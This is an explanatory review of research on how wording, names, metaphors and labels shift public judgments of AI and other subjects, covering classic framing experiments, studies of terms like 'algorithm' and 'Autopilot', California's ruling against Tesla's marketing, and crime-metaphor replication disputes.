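# How Tone and Framing Change Public Judgments of the Same AI Capabilities

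## What does it mean to describe the same AI capability in different ways?

A frame presents something in a way that makes some features more prominent than others. Researchers who study how frames change public judgments of artificial intelligence borrow most of their concepts and methods from older work in psychology and media studies, which dealt with disease outbreaks, ground beef and the Cold War.

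Suppose a hospital buys a program that examines photographs of moles and flags those that may be melanoma, a skin cancer. In tests, it classified 90 of every 100 photographs correctly. The hospital's press officer could describe this same program in several ways. She could call it "artificial intelligence" or "image-analysis software", or use a metaphor such as "a second pair of eyes" or "a junior doctor who never sleeps". She could report the test result as "right 90% of the time" or "wrong 10% of the time". A longer article could focus on the patients who now wait four months for a dermatologist, or on the melanomas the program will miss and the doctors who may stop checking for themselves.

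The two percentages are equivalency frames, which are different wordings of the same fact. The article about waiting patients and the article about missed melanomas are emphasis frames, which describe the same subject but select different true considerations. Names and metaphors are harder to classify this way. "Software" and "artificial intelligence" can refer to the same program but have different associations, and calling it a "junior doctor" suggests things nobody tested, such as that it improves with experience.

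Valence is whether a description presents something as good or bad, so "right 90% of the time" has positive valence. Tone is the attitude a text conveys through word choice, such as enthusiasm, alarm or neutrality. A description with negative valence can still have a neutral tone, as when a safety notice lists serious dangers matter-of-factly.

Emphasis frames are more common in the research than equivalency frames. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a count of 380 framing studies from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalency frames. But equivalency studies produced the field's most famous result.

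### The disease problem

For *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one problem, students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual "Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people, then chose between two programs to fight it.

One group of 152 people chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A separate group of 155 chose between the same two programs, now labeled C and D and described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose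 D, so only 22% supported the certain option, compared with 72% in the first group.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, which Kühberger sets out, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, the arithmetic runs as follows:

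| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Certain option |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 | Gamble |

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency of losses to weigh more than equal gains. The curvature causes the switch, since the factor multiplies both options in the second row and so cannot change which one is preferred.

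The effect is robust, though usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger reports that across more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63% of participants chose the certain option when it was described in terms of gains and 41% when it was described in terms of losses. That is a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study. The effect also depends on what the description leaves out. When the political scientist James Druckman told people that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the framing effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of the problem, starts from the observation that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether each option mentions the good outcome, the bad one or both.

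### Three kinds of valence framing

By the 1990s, researchers were getting contradictory results from positive and negative wordings. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) attributes this to researchers using one word, "framing", for three different procedures. One of these is risky choice framing, which changes people's willingness to take a risk, as in the disease problem.

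Attribute framing changes how people evaluate a single characteristic of an object. The standard example comes from *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, in which Levin and Gaeth labelled ground beef either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the "lean" beef more favorably, but the gap narrowed after they tasted it. The mole program's 90% and 10% figures are also examples of attribute framing, as are the success and error rates in studies of AI.

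Goal framing concerns whether a message is more persuasive when it stresses the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which female college students read a booklet about either the benefits of vaccination against the human papillomavirus or the drawbacks of going without it. The drawbacks version raised intention to get vaccinated only among those who had several sexual partners and rarely used contraception. Kühberger likewise finds no consistent evidence for goal framing, but strong evidence for risky choice framing and thinner, mostly positive evidence for attribute framing. Results for one kind of framing therefore don't reliably predict results for another, and the disease problem in particular is weak evidence of how people will rate a product.

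### Frames in the news

Journalists choose what a story is about, but they seldom choose between two logically identical sentences. The political communication scholar Robert Entman defines framing as selection and salience: a writer picks out some aspects of a perceived reality and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that a frame can do four things, which are to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and US support for the other side as the remedy.

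Two journalists could write opposing stories about the mole program without either writing a false sentence. One could define the problem as a shortage of dermatologists, blame tight budgets, call the waiting times unfair and recommend buying more software. The other could define it as hospitals handing diagnosis to a machine, blame cost-cutting, call the practice reckless and recommend a halt until results from independent trials are available.

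Entman treated what a text leaves out as being as important as what it includes, since readers can hardly weigh an interpretation they never encounter. He also located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, so finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader. He warned against simply counting positive and negative statements, which gives a worry in the last paragraph the same weight as a headline.

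### Why wording changes judgments

Descriptions affect judgments partly by bringing some considerations to mind more easily, an effect psychologists call priming. Describing beef as "25% fat" may call up "unhealthy" and make the beef seem worse. A description can also change how much weight people give to considerations they already had in mind. Flusberg and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment that separated these two effects. College students read a news report that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university either as a test of free speech or as a threat to public order. Those who read the free-speech version were more tolerant of the rally. If priming were responsible, they should also have recognized words like "liberty" faster in a reaction-time task, but they did not. The two groups did differ in how important they said free speech and public order were.

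Framing may also affect judgments through feelings. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues used the term "affect heuristic" for using one's current good or bad feeling about something as a shortcut for judging it. On this account, a cheerful article that makes a reader feel good about the mole program may lead them to judge it less risky, even if they learned nothing about its risks. Flusberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 30 years of communication research, which found that gain frames tend to produce positive emotions and loss frames negative ones, and that frames have more influence when those emotions are present. It is unclear how far this extends to attribute framing, where Kühberger reads recent work as pointing to thought more than feeling as the main driver.

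Both explanations make the reader look somewhat gullible. The remaining one does not.

### When it is reasonable to respond to wording

People learn from a speaker's choice of words as well as from their literal meaning. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore distinguished logical equivalence from what they called information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, framing effects count as irrational only when the statements are information equivalent.

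Suppose speakers are more likely to use a certain wording when some relevant background fact is true than when it is false. Then hearing that wording should raise a listener's confidence in the fact, and hearing the alternative should lower it. For example, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the mole program makes more errors than its rivals. Writers quote its error rate 60% of the time if this is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and otherwise quote its accuracy rate. A reader who sees the error rate should move to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. One who sees the accuracy rate should drop to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), about 33%, even though either rate can be calculated from the other.

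Speakers do seem to behave this way. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* reports an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of those whose die had one black side gave the number of black results, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention what happens more often than they expected. Listeners pick up on this too. Experimenters asked participants with one full glass and one empty glass to pour water from one into the other and hand over either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full.

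Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that the case is weaker for the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, 81% of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording carried information about their preference. But nearly everyone described the gamble by both outcomes, which the standard problem does not do. Another proposal is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the program described by deaths actually worse. Flusberg and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether people read the numbers this way.

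People do not always accept what they infer from wording. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,593 people on sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which implicitly makes boys the standard. In the first, among participants who did not name such sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% judged boys naturally better at math after that wording and 35% after the reverse. Among those who did name them, the figures were 51% and 29%. The second experiment used groups with no math stereotype, and noticing the sentence no longer weakened its effect. People apparently discounted the hint when they had a reason to object to it.

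The defense of readers who respond to wording has limits. Someone who already knows every rival program's error rate learns nothing from the wording, so it should not change their judgment. If a hospital always advertises accuracy, however good or bad the product, its wording is also uninformative, and a reader who still feels reassured by it has made a mistake.

### How a survey experiment isolates a frame

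Comparing people who happened to hear or read different wordings is not enough to show that the wording changed their responses. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study of nearly 200 emergency calls in Perth, Australia, in which callers' answers averaged 18 seconds when operators said "tell me exactly what happened" and 9 seconds when they said "tell me what's happened". But the operators chose the wording themselves, and may have chosen the second when a call already sounded urgent.

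A survey experiment removes that doubt by randomly assigning respondents to different texts or questions. Apart from chance variation, the groups differ only in what they read, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Many studies add a control group that receives no frame. Without one, a gap in trust between people who read "90% right" and people who read "10% wrong" could mean that the first wording raised trust, that the second lowered it, or both.

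To compare gaps across studies with different rating scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Say 200 people read that the mole program is right 90% of the time, and their trust in it averages 4.9 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Another 200 read that it is wrong 10% of the time, and their trust averages 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Because the groups are the same size, s is √((1.2² + 1.3²) / 2) ≈ 1.25, and d = 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means that about 63% of the first group trust the program more than the average member of the second does. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. Kühberger estimates d at about 0.60 for the disease problem, and older meta-analyses of goal-framed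 messages found about 0.10.

Some studies also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, such as "the wording changed trust" against "it did not". Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence for no effect, which helps readers tell whether a frame had no effect or the study was too small to detect one.

### Did the two groups receive the same facts?

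None of these statistics can show what a difference between groups means, because that depends on what people read. The most useful question about any framing study on AI is whether both groups received the same facts. If they did, the wording changed their judgments, through association, feeling or inference. If one group read about four-month waits and the other about missed melanomas, each learned something the other did not, and it would be odd to call their disagreement a bias.

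The 90% and 10% wordings pass this test, because a reader of either can work out the other. Benefit and risk articles usually fail it. Names and metaphors can fail because of what they imply, even when they state nothing new. Calling a system a "junior doctor" adds no test result, but a reader may reasonably take it to mean that a senior doctor checks the work. In studies of names and metaphors, it therefore matters what else the researchers told participants about the system, because a metaphor can mislead people far more when it is the only description they get.

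## Does the name of a system change how people judge it?

A name can change how people judge a system, mainly when they know little else about it, but the system's task usually matters more. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, tested this in two online experiments on software that makes or supports decisions about people.

They were partly worried about their own field, where some researchers described such software to participants as an "algorithm" and others called it "artificial intelligence" or a "computer program". Readers then compared the results as if the studies had all asked about the same thing. In many of those studies, participants learned almost nothing about the software except what it was called.

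### Ten terms and no description

The first experiment had 397 participants, about four in five of them from the UK. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of ten terms: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" and "technical system". They did not describe the system or its use. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the system, such as that it is complex or has intentions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

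"Artificial intelligence" averaged 3.76 for complexity, clearly above "computer" (3.25), "decision support system" (3.24) and "automated system" (3.19). It also scored highest of the ten terms for human-like qualities such as beliefs and desires, at 2.39, compared with 1.65 among people who rated "computer". But 2.39 is still on the "disagree" side of the scale, so on average participants did not think AI had these qualities.

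People rated "artificial intelligence" (4.01) about as competent as "computer program" (4.10) and "computer" (4.23), and more competent than "machine learning" (3.69), "decision support system" (3.45) and "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44). These ratings suggest that a company wouldn't make its product sound less capable by calling it a computer program instead of artificial intelligence.

The terms accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar participants found what they were rating, 18% of the variation in competence and 11% of the variation in complexity. Some of this probably reflects real differences between the things the terms describe. A computer has more uses than a decision support system, and two of the six competence questions asked about range of uses. Participants had no particular system to think about, so they may have been sensibly rating ten different things.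 The experiment therefore shows what the terms mean to people, which is not quite the same as showing how different terms change people's judgments of the same program.

The same participants also compared the system their term described with a human at 13 tasks, and the name made little difference. None of the other nine terms differed significantly from "artificial intelligence", and the average estimates for all ten were within about 0.18 points of each other on a five-point scale. The averages for the tasks were ten times as far apart, at about 1.84 points. People thought machines did best at predicting the weather and worst at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison hid some of the name's effect, because people comparing a system with a human may just think "not a human" and ignore the specific term.

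### One story with the name swapped

The second experiment addresses the question more directly, because everyone who read about a given job read the same story. Its 622 participants read stories taken from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system assigns a factory worker called Chris to check a machine component, using data on how often parts have broken down. In the other, it evaluates Chris's performance at a call center from the content and tone of his calls. The researchers described the decision-maker using six of the ten terms, plus "a manager" for comparison. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well, both on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

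| Who decides | Fairness: evaluating Chris | Fairness: assigning work | Trust: evaluating Chris | Trust: assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
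| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris, participants rated "artificial intelligence" lowest on both fairness and trust, and "sophisticated statistical model" highest among the machines. The gap between them is a Cohen's d of about 0.7 for fairness and 1.0 for trust, which is large for a change of a few words. But these are the best and worst of six terms, with about 40 people in each group, and picking out the extremes of several small groups exaggerates the difference. The study also didn't test "sophisticated artificial intelligence", so some of the advantage may come from the flattering adjective.

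The system's task affected ratings more than its name did. Averaged over the six terms, fairness ratings were 2.3 points higher when the system assigned work than when it evaluated Chris, and trust ratings were 2.0 points higher. The widest gaps between any two terms were 1.05 points for fairness and 1.19 for trust in the evaluation story, and 0.35 and 0.68 in the assignment story. No term brought the fairness rating of a machine that evaluates employees close to that of a human manager.

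No single term was rated best for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" was rated highest for evaluation and lowest for assignment, while "computer program" was near the bottom for evaluation and the highest of the machine terms for assignment. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people examine the word more closely when they are surprised to find a machine in the role. Hardly anyone is surprised by a factory system that schedules maintenance, so its name may matter less.

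One result makes the effect less certain. The researchers measured perceived justice with seven questions, such as whether the procedure was free of bias, and the terms made no significant difference to the combined score. They suggest that a term might raise some answers and lower others, so that the effect averages out. Some of the differences on single questions may also have arisen by chance, because single questions are noisier than a combined score.

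Still, the choice of word could have decided whether Lee's earlier study appeared to replicate. Lee found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager for assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four terms, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager. One of those terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording alone does not explain why the results differed. With about 45 people per group, chance could also have affected which terms produced a significant difference.

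Langer and colleagues expect the name to matter less when people have better evidence, such as a test showing that the system is right 95% of the time. They did not test this, and they measured only what people said, not whether people would use the system. If they are right, the hospital that bought the mole program has less reason to worry about calling it "software" or "AI" once it has published the error rate.

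### What the words bring to mind

Names matter partly because people apply them to different things. For a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave each of 2,000 people one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten applications used it, including virtual assistants, Google Search, Netflix recommendations and industrial robots. For every application except social robots, the share of people who ticked it depended on the term, even after correcting for running ten tests. People given "automation" ticked about one more application than people given "AI", and people given "robotics" ticked about half an application fewer, after adjusting for how long they spent on the survey.

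Some of the answers were careless. Zhang and Dafoe noticed that some respondents given the term "robotics" had not ticked the items containing the word "robots", and found that this was linked to how long people took to complete the survey. Even so, people answering a poll about "AI" and people answering a poll about "automation" are partly judging different products.

In the same survey, each person saw one of three versions of a statement that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. This time the wording made no significant difference, and the averages differed by less than a tenth of a point. People may picture different machines for each term but still think they all need careful management. But 82% of Americans agreed overall, which left little room for any wording to raise support.

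People also attach feelings to names. Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020) point out in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence* that a company could call the same product a chat bot, a chat program or a chat AI. They asked Americans on a paid survey site to rate how good, powerful and active each of 25 technology labels seemed, on a scale from −4 to 4, and analyzed 59 sets of answers.

On a scale from bad to good, "a bot" was the only label rated below zero, at −0.38. "An artificial intelligence" scored 1.13, "a robot" 1.27, "a software program" 1.46 and "a laptop" 2.11. Respondents rated "an artificial intelligence" as slightly less good than "a software program" but considerably more powerful (1.41 versus 0.76). The researchers also matched each label to the human role with the most similar ratings in an existing database. The closest match for "a bot" was a bureaucrat, and for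 "a laptop" it was "myself as I really am".

Labels that people heard more often tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.52), and labels for things that seemed to act on their own tended to get worse ones (−0.55). If familiarity drives the ratings, they will have changed since 2020, when few people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation. Individual ratings also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 1.6 for "an artificial intelligence" and 2.0 for "a bot". Participants rated all the labels instead of being randomly assigned one, and seeing them together encourages people to contrast them. Shank and colleagues measured feelings about the words alone, so their results don't show whether a bank's customers would like its chat service less if the bank called it a bot.

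### "Autopilot" and other names for driver assistance

Many new cars have a system that controls speed and lane position at the same time, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Manufacturers sell these systems under names that range from modest to grand, and a driver who misunderstands what a name means can die.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five system names: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), participants saw only the names, without the car brands or any other information. Each answered questions about two randomly chosen names.

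Of the people asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. More people thought it would be safe to text or read a book while using Autopilot than with the other names. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

The answers about hands-off driving also conflicted with how the systems worked. Of the five, only Super Cruise didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Yet drivers were most willing to let go with a system that required their hands on the wheel.

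This survey is about as close as the research on cars comes to testing a name by itself. But by 2019, Tesla had used "Autopilot" for years, and fatal crashes had put the name in the news. Some drivers surely recognized it and answered based on what they had heard about Teslas, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of its reputation.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) had 90 participants drive the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. None had driven with such a system before. Half learned about the system under the invented name "DriveAssist" and half under the invented name "AutonoDrive". Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode along for a demonstration.

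After the briefing, participants said whether they expected the system to control the car without their help in each of 18 situations. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven of the situations, while chance alone would produce about one such difference. One of the seven was driving through a tollbooth with a speed limit of 10 miles per hour, which the system could not handle. The AutonoDrive group was also more confident on all eight questions about avoiding a collision. But nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to keep paying attention.

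The name was only one of many differences between the two conditions, so this result is not proof that a name can mislead drivers. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with her hands on her lap near the wheel, but the driver in the AutonoDrive booklet was smiling, with her hands behind her head. The AutonoDrive video had an energetic narrator who rushed through the limitations in a flat voice, and in the live demonstration the researcher threw up his hands and personally vouched for the system.

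Neither version contained false statements or left out important safety information, so the study is good evidence that emphasis and tone can create overconfidence when the basic facts stay the same. But it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence came from the name "AutonoDrive". Researchers would need four groups to measure this, one for each combination of name and briefing (cautious or upbeat).

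Surveys of owners are even harder to interpret. In a later survey, Super Cruise users, rather than Autopilot users, were the most likely to think the system made an otherwise unsafe activity safe, and ProPILOT users were the least likely. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests several reasons, including the systems' designs and names, and television commercials in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were also men.

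### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, and in December 2025 it ruled that the company had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The case also covered Tesla's website, which had described a system designed to make trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

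An administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state's DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer license. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licenses.

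The judge objected to the two names for different reasons. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes the ruling as placing "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading people through ambiguity, and as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". This distinction is useful for framing research because drivers can disagree about what "Autopilot" implies, while "Full Self-Driving" is a claim about what the car does. Replacing "Full Self-Driving" with "driver assistance" therefore corrects a false claim as well as changing the frame.

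Tesla has since sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved the names confused anyone about whether the cars needed a driver. Electrek, which is openly scornful of the lawsuit, reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. The poll doesn't show how much confusion the names caused, since some buyers might also be confused about a system called "Driving Assistant Plus". The IIHS survey is more relevant to Tesla's argument because it did compare names.

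### "Trustworthy" cars and AI-written news

Langer and colleagues wonder whether the European Commission's ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" would have attracted less attention if they had been called guidelines for "trustworthy computer programs".

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people online guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to those judgments, although the researchers had expected the "trustworthy" text to lower ratings of blame and accountability, partly because of a pilot with 43 people. "Trustworthy" did raise some general ratings, including how easy people thought the technology would be to use and how much they trusted it in the way one trusts a person. The word seems to have improved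 people's general impression of the technology without changing their judgments of specific cases, though the rest of the guidelines may also have affected the results.

A label can also identify who wrote a text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article that looked like a BBC page. It was about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For half the readers, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The sample is unusually good for this field because the researchers drew it at random from postal addresses instead of relying on survey volunteers.

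Readers of the labeled version rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also 0.10 points less interested in learning more about the policy, on a four-point scale. Their support for basic income and their general worry about misinformation did not change.

Half the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that the label's accuracy penalty was about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it, although they had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. They suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

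Both groups read the same article, but only one learned who had written it. Trusting a text less because a chatbot wrote it isn't necessarily a mistake, especially in 2024, when chatbots often got facts wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that the word "AI" biases people. It is better evidence that the label has a narrow effect, which doesn't extend to people's views on the policy.

### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

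The largest attempt to change the name of AI began in September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that the order covers government communications, reports and websites where the law allows, but does not bind private companies or news organizations. Its stated reason is that official terms should reflect what the technology can do and the opportunities it creates. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Trump complains that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake".

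Experts who spoke to the news agency AFP for that article doubted that the new name would help. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called the idea that it would reverse public opinion "wishful thinking". He thought it might backfire, because if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" sounds far more worrying. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, pointed out that "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence, not just simulating it.

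These are predictions, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gives people one name or the other, so the effect of the renaming on public opinion is unmeasured. In November, the CNN analyst Harry Enten reported that "artificial intelligence" was ahead in Google searches in all 50 states, and cited polling that put approval of Trump's handling of AI at 30%. Neither figure measures that effect, because searches only show which term people type and the approval rating reflects what they think of Trump.

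Existing research gives Dube's worry some support. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing "AI", by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. But high-level machine intelligence is a different and more powerful technology, so people may have objected to the technology rather than its name. "Super intelligence" raises the same problem because it sounds like a claim about capability. Someone who hears it used for a spam filter could form a false belief about spam filters, or could stop taking the term seriously.

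Sher and McKenzie's point that listeners can learn about a speaker from the choice between two terms also applies to the new name. Trump has said that the White House will treat anyone who refuses the term as an "enemy". Elon Musk and Meta have adopted it, and a Washington lobbyist told AFP that companies would probably use it when dealing with the administration. A Trump supporter and a Trump opponent may draw opposite conclusions about the technology from the same name. An experiment on the renaming would therefore need to vary the speaker as well as the name, and report the results separately by party.

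## Do metaphors and human-like descriptions change what people believe about AI?

Human-like descriptions of AI do little to change what readers believe about it, at least in a single sitting. Metaphors can influence opinions on other subjects, but the effect in the best-known example has turned out to be much weaker than it first appeared.

A metaphor such as "a junior doctor" invites readers to infer more about an AI system than a plain name does. Critics of how companies and journalists write about AI worry that even ordinary verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" lead people to believe that software has a mind. Much of the case for taking such wording seriously comes from experiments about crime.

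### Crime as a beast or a virus

For *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short article on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. A later verb matched the metaphor, with crime either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both versions contained the same crime statistics.

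The psychologists sorted the suggestions into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools or less poverty. Enforcement made up 74% of the suggestions from the beast group and 56% of those from the virus group. When asked to underline the part of the article that had influenced them most, the vast majority of students chose the statistics, and only 15 chose the metaphor.

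In further experiments, changing just one word in the opening sentence still produced a gap (71% versus 54%). But there was no gap when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read an article without the metaphor, so having the word in mind was not enough. A metaphor in the last sentence did not affect which aspect of the problem people chose to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use an early metaphor to interpret the facts that follow. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reported later experiments in which the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

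Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then failed to find the effect in four experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a control condition that called crime "a problem". Participants ranked five policies and scored from 0 to 2, according to how many of their top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average score was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was called a problem. Reading about crime at all had a much larger effect than the choice of metaphor. In one experiment that measured opinions before and after reading, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, and the metaphor made no significant difference to the rise.

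Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the failure to replicate their crime-metaphor effect to how one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs, was classified. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because a small group of people had rated it that way in 2011, but 242 people surveyed in 2014 rated it closer to reform. Under the old coding, the two laboratories' combined data showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with people who read about crime as a virus slightly more likely to favor enforcement than those who read about it as a beast. Under the new coding, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose an enforcement policy first.

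Thibodeau and Boroditsky's recoding of answers after a failed replication is weak evidence, but they have better evidence from a new experiment with 521 people. It dropped the disputed policy and asked people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. If the metaphor made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment were 22 points apart, although in 2011 the psychologists had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties.

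Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication with 115 German speakers, but the result is fragile. They left out the 26% of people who proposed enforcement and reform equally, and used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. When they handled the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

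These metaphors can probably move opinion on crime by a few percentage points, rather than the 18 points found in the first experiment. Addison was also an easy case because nobody already had an opinion about the city, whereas most people already have some opinion about AI.

### The metaphors Americans choose for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Fewer people compared AI to a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%, or 57 people). Those who called it a thief often thought it copied artists and writers.

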